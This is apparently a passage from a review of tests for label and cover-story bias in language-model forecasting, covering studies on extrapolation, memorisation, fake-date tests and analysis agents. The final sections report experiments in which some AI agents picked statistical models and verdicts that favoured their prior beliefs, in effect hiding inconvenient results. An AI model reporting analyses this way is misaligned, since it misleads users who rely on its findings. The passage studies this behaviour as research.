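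These six models date from 2023 and 2024, and they had to read values off a chart. The results are therefore more useful for knowing which errors to look for than for estimating how large those errors are in a current model given the numbers as text.

Overreaction also appears when the numbers are in text. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o 12 weekly returns for each of ten unnamed stocks and asked it to rank the stocks by the following week's return. They used 1,283 such sets from a website where people had competed at the same task. GPT-4o's rankings nearly matched those of the latest week. A stock that ranked one place higher that week ranked 0.91 places higher in GPT-4o's forecast, compared with 0.30 in people's forecasts. In the actual results the figure was −0.02, so the latest ranking was almost useless for predicting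 the next one.

Chen and colleagues also simulated monthly market returns with persistence from −0.9 to 0.9 and asked GPT-4o whether the market would rise, fall or stay level over the next six months. At a persistence of −0.9, a bad month usually follows a good one. If the latest return is one point above average, a forecaster who knew the process would expect the next six returns to total 4.2 points above average at a persistence of 0.9, and 0.2 points below at −0.9. GPT-4o's answers depended on the latest return about equally in both cases, with regression coefficients of 6.6 and 5.9.

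This looks worse than the larger models' performance in Bini and colleagues' experiment, where the one-step forecasts closely followed the true persistence. But GPT-4o also overreacted there, and Chen and colleagues gave it only 12 values instead of 40. Twelve values are too few to estimate persistence precisely, though they should be enough to tell a series that zigzags from one that drifts. The prompt also mentioned the stock market, so some of the insensitivity could come from what GPT-4o has learned about markets.

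GPT-4o's forecasts were also too optimistic and too certain. When Chen and colleagues gave it five to ten years of monthly returns for "a financial asset", its average forecast for the next month was 2.0%, although the returns in the prompts averaged 1.38%. Its 80% intervals contained 69% of the actual returns. Intervals running from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the past returns would have contained 78%.

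Subtracting the neutral forecast removes general extrapolation errors only if they are about the same size under every story. A tester can check this on the mean-reverting series by estimating the persistence implied by the forecasts separately for each label. If the estimated persistence is 0.85 for type A events and 0.60 for diesel sales, the label has changed how the model uses recent values, and an average shift doesn't fully describe the effect. The same method would work for a model fine-tuned to overreact less, though its neutral forecasts would differ.

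### Relabelling returns as cash flows

Chen and colleagues also ran something close to a cover-story test. They gave GPT-4o the numbers from the stock-ranking task but described them as quarterly changes in companies' cash flows. Each additional percentage point in the latest value raised the forecast rank by 0.388 places with the original label and by 0.395 places with the new one. They concluded that GPT-4o extrapolates from financial data in much the same way whatever the label.

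If we treat the two estimates as independent, their standard errors imply a change between −6% and +9%. So this label had little effect on how strongly GPT-4o reacted to the latest number, which is some support for subtracting a neutral forecast.

This result is much weaker evidence that labels don't affect forecasts in general. Because GPT-4o only ranked the companies, a label that raised or lowered all ten forecasts equally would not have changed the ranking. Neither label gave any information about which of the ten unnamed companies would do better, either. In the formula, the forecasts from the two priors were probably so close that even a model with a prior weight of 1 would have shown little shift.

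The format of the data mattered more. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4o the same price history either as a line of prices or as bars of monthly returns. Its forecasts were 1.76 percentage points higher with the bars, which is another reason to keep the format the same under every story.

An experiment on people also found no detectable effect of labels, but it has similar limits. Landier, Ma and Thesmar (2018), in *New Experimental Evidence on Expectations Formation*, simulated series with the statistical properties of US GDP growth, inflation, stock returns and house-price growth. Some participants read which of these their series resembled, while others read only that it was a random process. Overreaction did not detectably differ between the two groups for any of the four series.

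Each group had only about 35 people, though, and every label matched the data. The participants also saw 40 past values before their first forecast, so they had little need for a prior, and even a perfect Bayesian might have made nearly the same forecasts with and without the label. A short series with a story that contradicts the data would be a much stronger test.

### Reading the results

The prior weight is most informative when the tester compares it across series of different lengths. The table's first row repeats the justified weights from the side-effects example, and the other rows are invented results for an opposed story.

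| Result | 8 points | 12 points | 16 points | 24 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justified prior weight | 0.276 | 0.101 | 0.045 | 0.014 |
| No effect | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Effect that shrinks with data | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Effect that persists | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Effect that runs against the prior | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

If a label has no effect, the tester should first check whether the model has a prior about the labelled quantity. If the model gives the same forecast for diesel sales and type A events before it sees any data, there is no prior for the test to detect. If it does have a prior, ignoring the label meets the instruction standard but fails the coherence standard with eight data points, where the prior should get about a quarter of the weight.

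The shrinking weights in the table are those of a forecaster who uses Bayes' rule and makes only one mistake, assuming that the noise has an SD of 8 when it is really 4. Such a forecaster learns from the data too slowly, much like the models that undercounted coin flips. This biases forecasts from a short series but matters little for a user with two years of monthly data.

A weight that stays near 0.40 is a more serious problem, unless the label implies a ceiling or a coming change of direction. The tester should look at the weight as well as the shift in points, because the gap between the data's forecast and the prior's grows from 30 points at 8 months to 62 at 24. If the story effect stayed at −8.3 points throughout, the weight would fall from 0.28 to 0.13. That fall could look like normal updating, but 0.13 is still far above the justified 0.014.

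A negative weight means that the diesel label raised the forecast for a rising series. The model may have treated a site where diesel sales are still growing as unusual, and so predicted that its sales would keep growing. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3.2 moved towards contradicting examples faster when the variables were named. But the tester may also have measured the prior wrongly, or the model may be reacting to the word "diesel" itself.

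The falling copy of the series helps separate these explanations. If the label raises both forecasts, a larger rise for the falling series suggests that the model expects diesel sales to grow, while roughly equal rises suggest that it is reacting to the word itself. If the label raises the forecast for the rising series and lowers it for the falling one, the model is exaggerating whatever in the data departs from its expectations.

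## Testing on real forecasting problems, where the text may be informative

Suppose the tester replaces the invented counts with a real dealer's diesel car sales. The label "diesel car sales" is now true, and it may carry information about the coming months that the eight numbers don't, so lowering the forecast could be right. Because nobody knows the process behind a real series, the tester can't calculate the best possible forecast. The tester therefore has to use the accuracy standard and check, over many series, whether the forecasts come closer to the outcomes with the label or without it.

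This comparison can mislead if the model's training text included the outcomes, because the label may help the model recall them. The forecasts would then be very accurate, and the tester would credit the label with an improvement that won't carry over to outcomes the model hasn't seen, such as next year's sales.

### Text that supplies what the numbers lack

*Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) presents 71 forecasting tasks that a model can't do well from the numbers alone. The tasks use 2,644 series from seven areas, including unemployment rates, cash withdrawals and fire-brigade call-outs, with accompanying text written by hand. Some texts explain what the series measures, while others describe its longer history, a related variable or a coming event.

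In one task, a model can't predict from the numbers alone that the series is about to drop to zero. The text says that the numbers measure solar power, so the model can infer that production stops at night. A user would want the model to use the cover story here. In another task, the text says that a cash machine will be out of service on certain days, and the researchers set the withdrawals on those days to zero to match.

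The score compares the spread of 25 forecasts with the outcome, gives extra weight to the periods that the text is about, and penalises forecasts that break a stated limit. Lower scores are better. The 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 0.159 with the text, 67.1% better than without it. Chronos, a time-series foundation model (one pretrained on many numeric series), reads no text and scored 0.326. Llama's gain was large partly because it forecast much worse without the text than its overall result suggests.

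Text also led to some very large errors. Williams and colleagues counted a forecast as a significant failure if it missed by at least five times the range of the true values. GPT-4o had the best average rank, but its average score was a weaker 0.274 (lower is better), partly because of failures like one on a task whose text used scientific notation. The researchers capped the score for each failure at 5, but one failure in every 50 attempts would still raise an average of 0.15 by about 0.1. The smallest model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, failed often enough that its average was worse with the text than without it. A tester who looks only at the typical forecast would miss these failures.

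The benchmark's bigger limitation for studying bias is that its texts are true and relevant by design. Human reviewers judged them helpful in 95% of the cases they checked, so a model that always relied on the text would do well. The 67.1% therefore shows that a model can use good information, but not that it would give less weight to a misleading label.

### Text from ordinary datasets

Text helps much less reliably when it wasn't written to be essential to the forecast. In *Does Multimodality Lead to Better Time Series Forecasting?*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compared forecasting methods on 14 datasets that pair numbers with text. Methods that read only the numbers had the lowest squared error on six datasets and the lowest absolute error on seven. Language models prompted with numbers and text came first on only two. Systems that join a numeric forecaster to a text model came first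 on most of the rest.

That ranking compares different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the text. When the researchers gave each language model the same series with and without the accompanying text, the models that did worst with the numbers alone gained the most from the text. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern in Siddiqui and colleagues' income test.

A controlled experiment by Zhang and colleagues helps explain why the two studies differ. They generated series whose trend changed, and added a text such as "decreasing trend". When the change came exactly where the forecast began, only the text revealed it, and adding the text cut the mean squared error from 0.811 to 0.477. When the change was already visible in the numbers, the text cut the error only from 0.449 to 0.428. These figures come from a numeric forecaster trained jointly with a text model, so a prompted language model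 might behave differently. But the same reasoning should apply to it. An aligned story adds little when the trend is already obvious, and the solar power label helps because the daytime readings contain no sign of the coming night.

*Context information can be more important than reasoning for time series forecasting* (Yang, 2025) appears to directly test the effect of descriptions. Yang gave GPT-4o-mini four sets of series, including daily visitor numbers, city temperatures and electricity use. The basic prompt was a sentence that gave the dates and what the numbers measured. Other prompts also told the model to think step by step or to separate the trend from the seasonal pattern. On visitor numbers, the basic prompt had the lowest mean absolute error, 6.6, against 7.2 to 10.2 for the others. On temperatures, a prompt with a worked example of step-by-step reasoning had a lower error than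 the basic prompt, 5.4 against 6.1.

The title is a stronger claim than this design can support. Every prompt, basic or reasoning, contained the same description, so Yang's results don't show how much the description contributed. They do show that reasoning instructions often added little for a small 2024 model, which frequently made arithmetic mistakes in its reasoning.

One of the model's answers does illustrate the risk. The model used the label to justify an adjustment that the label didn't support, predicting a slightly higher temperature for 1 October "due to typical October weather patterns". October is cooler than September in most of the northern hemisphere, and the prompts identified places only by number, so they didn't indicate the hemisphere.

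### Text that contradicts the numbers

None of these comparisons includes text that is wrong. *Beyond Numerical Time Series* (2026) added such text to a benchmark of real events, by swapping in irrelevant text or attaching the right text to the wrong time, and found that accuracy depended on both relevance and timing. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) made the text contradict the numbers. They used generated series, which let them control which source was right.

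Each prompt listed 16 readings of a "risk" between 0 and 1, taken one minute apart, gave a short written summary of the same period, and asked whether the next reading would be above or below 0.5. To create a conflict, the researchers wrote the summary from a second series with the opposite outcome. For example, the readings might stay near 0.15 while the summary described a rise to a high level. The numbers were right in half the cases and the text in the other half.

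The seven models were small and open, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. All were highly accurate when given only one correct source. When the sources conflicted, the four Qwen3 models favoured the numbers, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B leaned towards the text, and Gemma-2-9B was the most balanced. Llama and Mistral were also slightly worse at reading the numbers alone, which may partly explain why they relied on the text. Size didn't predict the preference within the Qwen3 family.

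The source that came last had more influence on nearly every model. Coming last increased the text's influence much more than the numbers' influence. Cover stories usually come before the numbers, so a test that always uses that order may underestimate how much a story affects the forecast when a user pastes in a table and explains it afterwards.

Carletti and colleagues also varied the reasons for trusting one source over another. The models followed a newer source over an older one fairly consistently. They were worse at discounting an unreliable source, such as a summary with a note that it came from corrupted data. They did worst when a wrong prediction was attributed to an external forecasting tool. Qwen3 and Gemma often had accuracy near zero when the prompt gave the correct evidence first and the tool's prediction last. If a cover story includes someone else's forecast, the model may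 follow that forecast and largely ignore the subject.

### The same risk in a patient, a machine and an asset

The most relevant part of the experiment changed what the risk referred to but kept the task the same. The generic version described a system's "risk", while the others described a patient's "deterioration risk", a machine's "failure risk" and an asset's "financial distress risk". The table shows the average change in accuracy from the generic version, in percentage points, ignoring direction.

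| Model | Numbers only | Conflict, numbers right | Conflict, text right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 7 | 6 |

The "numbers only" column is close to a cover-story test, since those prompts had no summary and only the subject changed. The subject made no measurable difference for four of the seven models, but it made a large difference for Mistral. With only the written summary, no model's accuracy moved by more than a point.

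Small values in the table mean little because the table ignores the direction of each change, so random variation alone gives a positive number. With 1,000 cases per setting and an accuracy near 50%, chance could produce an average change of almost 2 points if each version used fresh series. When the models saw only numbers, changing which letter stood for "high", or the order of the two options, moved accuracy by 22 points for Mistral and 14 for Llama. These two models were unstable in general, so their sensitivity to the subject may have nothing to do with beliefs about patients or machines.

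The zeros also don't prove that a label has no effect. The next reading was always at least 0.35 away from the threshold of 0.5, so if the word "patient" had raised a model's estimate from 0.10 to 0.20, the answer would still have been "low". All four versions also described something undesirable, and none gave the model a reason to expect the risk to rise or fall. The table omits the direction, so we can't tell whether the healthcare version made any model more pessimistic. Asking the same models for the next reading as a number and reporting the signed difference from the generic version would answer that question with little extra work.

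### When the model already knows the answer

On real data, a label can also help a model recall the actual values. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that GPT-4o could state past unemployment rates to a tenth of a point and give the exact level of the S&P 500 share index on some dates, though not on others. They then told the model to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter would be above or below its long-run average. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% after. It was right for only two of the five quarters after its training data ended. That is too few quarters to measure its real skill, but no economist's forecasts are right 98% of the time, which suggests the model was recalling the earlier outcomes.

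Language models remember some subjects better than others. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Claude Sonnet 3.5 for US economic figures from memory. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for economic growth and 2.60 for growth in industrial production. It also mixed the first published growth figures with later revisions, which no forecaster at the time could have seen. Labelling one series "US unemployment" could therefore improve a forecast far more than labelling another "US industrial production", even if the model understood both subjects equally well.

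The model's errors roughly doubled on data from the last year or so before its training ended. It could still recall a good deal about that period, so a tester can't rely on the drop in accuracy to make recent data safe for testing.

Removing names and dates does not reliably stop a model from recognising the company or period a text describes. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o a transcript of a company's call with investors, with placeholders in place of names, places, dates and figures. It still identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, the quarter and the year. It recognised every such transcript from Apple, Meta and Microsoft. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the model it tested could often recognise the period from undated economic data.

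Recognising a period doesn't always improve the forecast, however. Lin and colleagues' simulation had its largest advantage over a simple rule, repeating last month's value, in the months whose figures the model could not recall. *SocietyBench* (2026) tests models on the course of five real events. Restoring the real names and dates changed the calibration score by only one point on average. Its questions are about events rather than numeric series, so a model may have less to memorise.

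Anonymising a text can also remove useful information carried by its names and numbers. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that language models predicted credit downgrades much better from the original texts than from anonymised ones, and that memory of the outcomes did not explain the difference. If accuracy drops when a tester replaces "diesel car sales" with "type A events", the model may have lost a cue to remembered outcomes, some legitimate knowledge, or both. Because masking and instructions have failed to remove recall, *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes diagnosing it instead.

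### Fake-date tests

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) describes a simple test that keeps the statistics in a prompt the same and changes the date. The prompts gave the latest US interest rate, inflation and economic growth, and asked for a forecast of one of the three a year ahead. One version used the real date, such as 15 May 2005, while the other presented the same statistics as if they came from early 2030. The date plays much the same part as a cover story.

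The tests check for two problems. Lookahead bias means using information from after the forecast date. Context bias can occur even without such information. A model asked to forecast from May 2021 was trained on text about the pandemic and the government's response, but it will have no such background for a month after its own release. Its accuracy on past dates will therefore overstate its accuracy in future.

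In test I, both prompts tell the model to use only the statistics provided and knowledge from more than three years before the real date. A model that follows this instruction should treat 2005 and 2030 the same, so a gap between the two sets of forecasts suggests lookahead bias. Test II moves the knowledge limit up to the real date, so the model can also use knowledge from those three years. A gap in test II suggests context bias if the model passed test I, but could come from either bias if it failed.

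Eliseev and Seleznev ran both tests on Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, using 80 dates from 2005 to 2025 and 100 forecasts per prompt. All three models failed both tests for all three indicators. The gaps were largest around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the pandemic in 2020.

The statistics for November 2008 showed growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. Under the real date, the models mostly treated these numbers as the start of a recession and forecast lower values for all three indicators. Under the 2030 date, they treated inflation as the greater risk. The figures for May 2021 were broadly similar, with growth of 0.4%, inflation of 4.2% and an interest rate of zero. This time the real date raised the growth forecasts, because the models drew on information about the recovery from the pandemic. In both cases, the real date shifted the forecasts in the direction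 the economy actually moved.

DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave a plausible explanation for 2008 without mentioning any forbidden events. Only the comparison with 2030 showed that the model gave the same argument less weight when the date was different.

A model might fail the test without lookahead bias, either because it mistakes the stated current date for the limit on its knowledge or because it reacts to the number 2030. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev set the knowledge limit at August 2025 and moved the forecast date as far as 2035. The forecasts usually changed much less than they did between the real and fake dates. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month, but large gaps remained after the researchers matched the months. Each prompt also gave only one recent value per indicator, so these results are better evidence of how a date changes the reading of a few statistics than of how it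 changes the extrapolation of a long trend.

### A procedure for real data

The safest way to rule out memory is to forecast values that don't exist yet. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does this for economic indicators, collecting models' estimates before the official figures come out. A test of cover stories can work the same way:

1. Choose many series whose next values will appear after the model's release. Local and frequently updated ones, such as weekly call-outs at a fire station, give results sooner.
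2. Write a true, a neutral and a false description of each series. For a dealer's diesel sales, these could be "diesel car sales", "type A events" and "electric car sales". Keep the rest of the prompt identical.
3. Turn off web search, collect about 20 forecasts under each description in separate conversations, and store them before the outcome appears.
4. Ask the model, in another conversation, to identify the series from the neutral prompt. If it can, the neutral description isn't hiding the subject.
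5. When the outcome appears, calculate the error of each median forecast. Divide it by the average past error of a simple method, such as repeating the last value, so that series with large values don't dominate.

Comparing the true and neutral descriptions shows whether the label helps. The false description shows how far the model will follow a wrong label. The errors in this table are invented.

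| True | Neutral | False | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | The model uses the true label and isn't misled by the false one |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | The model follows the label whether or not it is true |
| 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | Even the true label makes forecasts worse |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | The label has no net effect on accuracy |

Under the accuracy standard, only the third row shows a bias in ordinary use, where labels are true. In the last row, the label may still change individual forecasts, with the gains and losses in accuracy cancelling out.

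The choice of false description can determine which row of the table a test's results match. In Ma and colleagues' regression tests, predictions with names from an unrelated field were about as accurate as predictions with no names, so a plausible false label is a harder test than an absurd one. *TSFM Meets LLM* (2026), which combines a language model's forecasts with those of a numeric forecaster, paired 1,000 generated series with text that stated either the true future trend or its opposite. The mean error was 2.80 with true text, 2.93 for the numeric forecaster alone and 3.03 with false text. Given these errors, adding text would reduce the mean error overall if the text were true more than about 43% of the time.

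A true label can also push forecasts in the right direction but too far. The tester can check this by comparing the shift that the label caused with the shift that would have made the neutral forecast correct:

warranted share = sum of (shift × needed shift) / sum of shift².

Suppose the true label shifts three forecasts by −12, +5 and −8, when shifts of −6, +4 and −1 were needed to match the outcomes. The warranted share is (72 + 20 + 8) / (144 + 25 + 64) = 0.43. Every shift was in the right direction, but the average error rose from 3.7 to 4.7. A share of 1 means the shifts were about the right size, and a share below 0.5 means the label increased the squared error. As with the prior weight, the tester should use separate halves of the neutral samples to calculate the actual and needed shifts.

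Real outcomes are less independent than generated ones. A new tax on diesel cars will lower sales at every dealer in the country, so the tester may learn little more from 200 series in the same month than from a few. The test should therefore run over many months, and the tester should resample whole months, with all their series, when calculating an interval. Recording how long after the model's release each forecast was due also helps, because a label's value depends partly on the model's information about current conditions, and a gain measured one month after release may have shrunk a year later.

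## Testing agents that choose their own analysis

In the tests so far, the model had to come up with the next number itself. An agent, meaning a language model that can run commands and act on the results, can instead write code, fit a model to the series and report whatever the code computes. That removes most arithmetic mistakes, but the agent now has to decide which months to fit, whether to use a line or a curve, and which points to drop as outliers. For the test series (107, 101, 108, 117, 111, 120, 116, 128), those decisions matter a lot:

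| Analysis | Forecast for month 12 |
|---|---|
| Straight line through all eight months | 136 |
| Straight line without the final 128 | 131 |
| Straight line through the last four months | 145 |
| Quadratic curve | 148 |
| Logarithmic curve, which flattens with time | 124 |

With eight noisy data points, an analyst could defend any of these. An agent that expects diesel sales to fall could choose the logarithmic curve and report 124, and anyone who checked its code would find no error. That is 12 points below the straight line, a larger gap than the 8.3 points that the prior justified in the side-effects example.

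Agents make different choices even without a cover story. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude agents estimate yearly trends from ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found a rise of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be correct because the share price rose. The choices also depended on the model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one family of statistics and every Opus agent used another. A tester will therefore learn very little from one run per label, and needs many runs of the same model under every label.

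### Identical data under three labels

In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Eddie Yang (2026) ran the experiment closest to a cover-story test for agents. Each of three tasks came with invented data and three labels. The labels work like aligned, neutral and opposed stories, but they concern a yes-or-no claim rather than the direction of a trend.

| Question | Opposed | Neutral | Aligned | Truth |
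|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the exposure cause pharyngeal (throat) cancer? | COVID-19 vaccination | Exposure X | Alcohol | Yes, odds ratio 1.8–1.9 |
| Did fraud add over 0.5 points to the winner's margin? | United States, 2024 | Country X | Venezuela, 2024 | Yes, about 0.9 points |
| Is the attacker more likely than not to win decisively in 2028? | China against Taiwan | State A against State B | Turkey against Cyprus | Yes, probability 0.58 |

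The odds ratio divides the odds of cancer among exposed people by the odds among everyone else, so a ratio of 1 means no effect. The medical data had 20,000 patient records, and the election data covered 12,000 to 16,000 polling units. For the military question, the agents had to combine 31 historical cases, 76 expert assessments and 736 simulation runs. Yang built each dataset so that analysis choices that looked reasonable could lead to either answer.

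Yang tested four agents: GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They could inspect the files, write code and fit any number of models, but had no web access. Each dataset had ten versions, and each agent analyzed every version five times under each label, for a total of 1,800 runs.

The right answer was always "yes", so an agent that relied on its beliefs would be wrong under the opposed label and right under the aligned one. A high score under the aligned label, alcohol, is therefore not evidence of a good analysis.

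### Measuring the agents' beliefs

Before the agents saw any data, Yang showed them two claims at a time and asked which was more likely. Each task had three claims, which make three pairs. Yang showed each pair in both orders, with nine wordings of the question and three wordings of the claims, for a total of 3 × 2 × 9 × 3 = 162 comparisons per task.

A Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It gives each claim a strength θ and assumes that the agent picks claim j over claim k with probability

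P(j over k) = e^θⱼ / (e^θⱼ + e^θₖ).

Suppose there were only two claims and the agent picked alcohol over vaccination in 45 of 54 comparisons. Yang added half a win to each side, so the odds are 45.5 to 9.5 and the difference in strength is ln(45.5/9.5) ≈ 1.6. If the agent picked alcohol all 54 times, the difference would be ln(54.5/0.5) ≈ 4.7, but without the extra half-wins it would be infinite.

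The claims' scores were in the intended order for every agent and task, except that GPT-5.6 Sol rated the unnamed State A less likely to win than China.

However, the scores measure how consistently an agent prefers one claim, not how much more likely it thinks that claim is. An agent that gave alcohol a 90% chance of causing the cancer and vaccination 1% would pick alcohol every time, and so might an agent that gave them 2% and 1%. Under Bayes' rule, the label should affect the first agent's conclusions far more than the second's. The scores can therefore show whether a shift went in the direction of the agent's beliefs, but not whether it was larger than those beliefs justified.

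### How the conclusions changed

In the medical task, changing "vaccination" to "alcohol" raised the share of "yes" answers by 84 percentage points for Claude, 70 for Gemini and 88 for GLM. The estimated odds ratios rose too. In the other two tasks, the agents generally reported more fraud for Venezuela than for the United States and better odds for Turkey than for China.

GPT-5.6 Sol was a partial exception. Its yes-or-no answers did not depend on the label in the medical and military tasks, though both its answers and its estimates shifted somewhat in the election task. Yang read its reasoning and found that the model often applied a fixed analytical rule whether or not the results matched its beliefs.

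That consistency may not carry over to other kinds of work. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) had agents search small collections of documents about invented facts. When the user suggested a wrong answer at the start, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, while Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable drop. The two results don't conflict, because the wrong idea here came from the user rather than from the model's own beliefs.

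Across Yang's twelve combinations of agent and task, larger differences in belief went with larger differences in conclusions. This supports a causal link less strongly than it seems to, because the largest differences of both kinds came from the medical task, which may also have left more room for a single analysis choice to change the answer.

### Telling belief from motivated reasoning

Yang separates three levels of behaviour, each of which takes more evidence to establish than the one before. A framing effect is any change in the conclusion when the label changes and the data stay the same. The effect is prior-aligned if the conclusion shifts in the direction of the agent's beliefs, which the tester must measure separately. Motivated reasoning means searching for evidence, or judging it, in ways that favour a preferred conclusion. An honest analyst with a strong prior might reach the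 same conclusion, so the tester also needs a record of the analysis to tell the two apart.

The result of the medical task depended on which variables the agent adjusted for. Adjusting for patients' characteristics from before the exposure gave the right odds ratio. The data also recorded clinic visits and medications during the follow-up period after the exposure, and adjusting for those made the harm look smaller.

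An agent might make different adjustments for vaccines and alcohol because it assumes the two affect clinic visits differently. To test this, Yang built a second dataset in which the exposure had no effect. Adjusting for the earlier characteristics again gave the right answer, but adjusting for follow-up visits and medications now made the exposure look harmful. An agent that relies only on its assumptions about clinic visits should make the same adjustments for a given label in both datasets, while one that chooses adjustments to reach a particular answer should change them between datasets.

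The table shows how many commands the agents ran after first fitting the correct model, and how often their preferred model included the follow-up variables. Each cell gives the figure for alcohol, then for vaccination.

| Agent | Commands, real harm | Commands, no effect | Follow-up variables, real harm | Follow-up variables, no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.1 / 4.5 | 1.7 / 1.5 | 6% / 66% | 0% / 0% |
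| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16.0 / 19.2 | 17.6 / 14.2 | 0% / 8% | 12% / 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.9 / 4.2 | 3.7 / 3.2 | 40% / 72% | 20% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.0 / 5.2 | 4.8 / 5.1 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

When the correct model showed that vaccination was harmful, Claude and GLM worked longer than when it showed the same for alcohol, and they often ended up with a model that showed less harm. When the correct model showed no harm, neither ever chose the follow-up variables for vaccination, which a fixed belief about clinic visits can't easily explain.

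The evidence from the number of commands is weaker. Claude's supposed reversal in the no-effect data is a difference of about a tenth of a command. Gemini's choices of model did reverse, but each percentage comes from 50 runs, so its 8% and 12% are only four and six runs. GPT-5.6 Sol shows no such pattern in its choices. Yang calls the evidence for motivated reasoning "suggestive", which seems right.

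There is also a Bayesian explanation that the reversed design doesn't rule out. A surprising result is some evidence that the method was wrong, just as a bathroom scale that reads 400 kg is probably broken. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1% chance that vaccination causes this cancer and a 95% chance that alcohol does. Before seeing any results, it is 80% sure that the model without follow-up variables is the right one, and it assumes that one of the two models gives the true answer. In the data with real harm, Bayes' rule lowers its confidence in that model under the vaccination label to

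(0.8 × 0.01) / (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99) ≈ 0.04,

but raises it to 0.99 under the alcohol label. In the no-effect data, the confidence is almost 1 for vaccination and 0.17 for alcohol. This agent would switch models just as a motivated one would, though it only wants to be accurate.

The switch is still a problem. The data dictionary listed the visits and medications as coming from the follow-up period, which was a good reason to leave them out whatever the result. An agent that still doubted the result could have reported an odds ratio of 1.85 and concluded "no", because the answer form had separate fields for the estimate and the verdict. Instead, it used its choice of method to hide what it believed. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that some agents choose methods partly for the results they produce, but much weaker evidence about why.

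Some of the label's influence came after the modelling. In the no-effect data, Claude never preferred a model with follow-up variables, and its average odds ratio was nearly the same under every label. It still answered "yes" in 24% of the alcohol runs and none of the vaccination runs. GLM answered "yes" in 74% of its alcohol runs, although its preferred model used the follow-up variables in only 20%. Nearly identical estimates led to different verdicts, as we would expect from an agent that combines the data with a prior.

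These data also show that an agent can be consistent across topics and still be wrong. The correct answer was "no", but GPT-5.6 Sol answered "yes" in 26% of runs for vaccination, 40% for exposure X and 32% for alcohol.

The reversed design is easy to adapt to trends. Dropping the final 128 from the diesel series lowers the forecast from 136 to 131. If the final count is 112 instead, dropping it raises the forecast from 124 to 131. An agent is choosing outliers by their effect on the answer if it drops the last month only when this lowers the forecast for "diesel car sales" and only when this raises the forecast for "electric car sales". Here too, an agent that expected sales to fall might reasonably suspect that a high count was a typing error, so the tester should ask it to state its rule for outliers.

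Another possible test is to reveal the label before the analysis in some runs and after it in others. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, used the order of information as a test in experiments on people, because a Bayesian should end up with the same beliefs whichever piece comes first. But Carletti and colleagues found that language models often give extra weight to whatever comes last, so an order effect would not by itself prove motivated reasoning.

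### Making the task clearer

Yang also tested whether clearer instructions would reduce the effect, and reports the results for GLM-5.2. One variant of the medical task added a sentence saying the goal was to estimate the total causal effect of the exposure. The other included that sentence and stated more plainly that the visits and medications came after the exposure. The numbers in the data stayed the same.

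| Task | "Yes" for vaccination | "Yes" for alcohol | Gap in points | Gap in odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12% | 100% | 88 | 0.41 |
| Goal stated | 28% | 100% | 72 | 0.33 |
| Goal and timing stated | 46% | 100% | 54 | 0.15 |

The gap in the odds ratio fell by nearly two-thirds, but the gap in the verdicts fell by only about two-fifths. Clarifying the task seems to have corrected the choice of model more than the step from estimate to verdict. The equivalent for a trend would be to specify which months to fit and whether to use a straight line. Even then, an agent asked whether diesel sales are "really" rising could find a slope of 3 and still answer no.

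### When the experimenter assigns the belief

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) kept the label the same and changed the agents' beliefs. They gave each Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent a persona, a short description of who the agent is and what it thinks. In one task, all the agents analysed the same survey data to find out whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Half had the persona of a scientist who wanted tougher immigration laws, and half had the persona of a scientist who wanted looser ones. Other tasks concerned coffee, social media and gut bacteria.

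Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, kept a log of all 100, and picked one to report. The two immigration personas' estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points of welfare support for each point of immigration, compared with 2.8 among human research teams with opposing views. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real connection to welfare attitudes, the personas' estimates still differed by 0.8 points.

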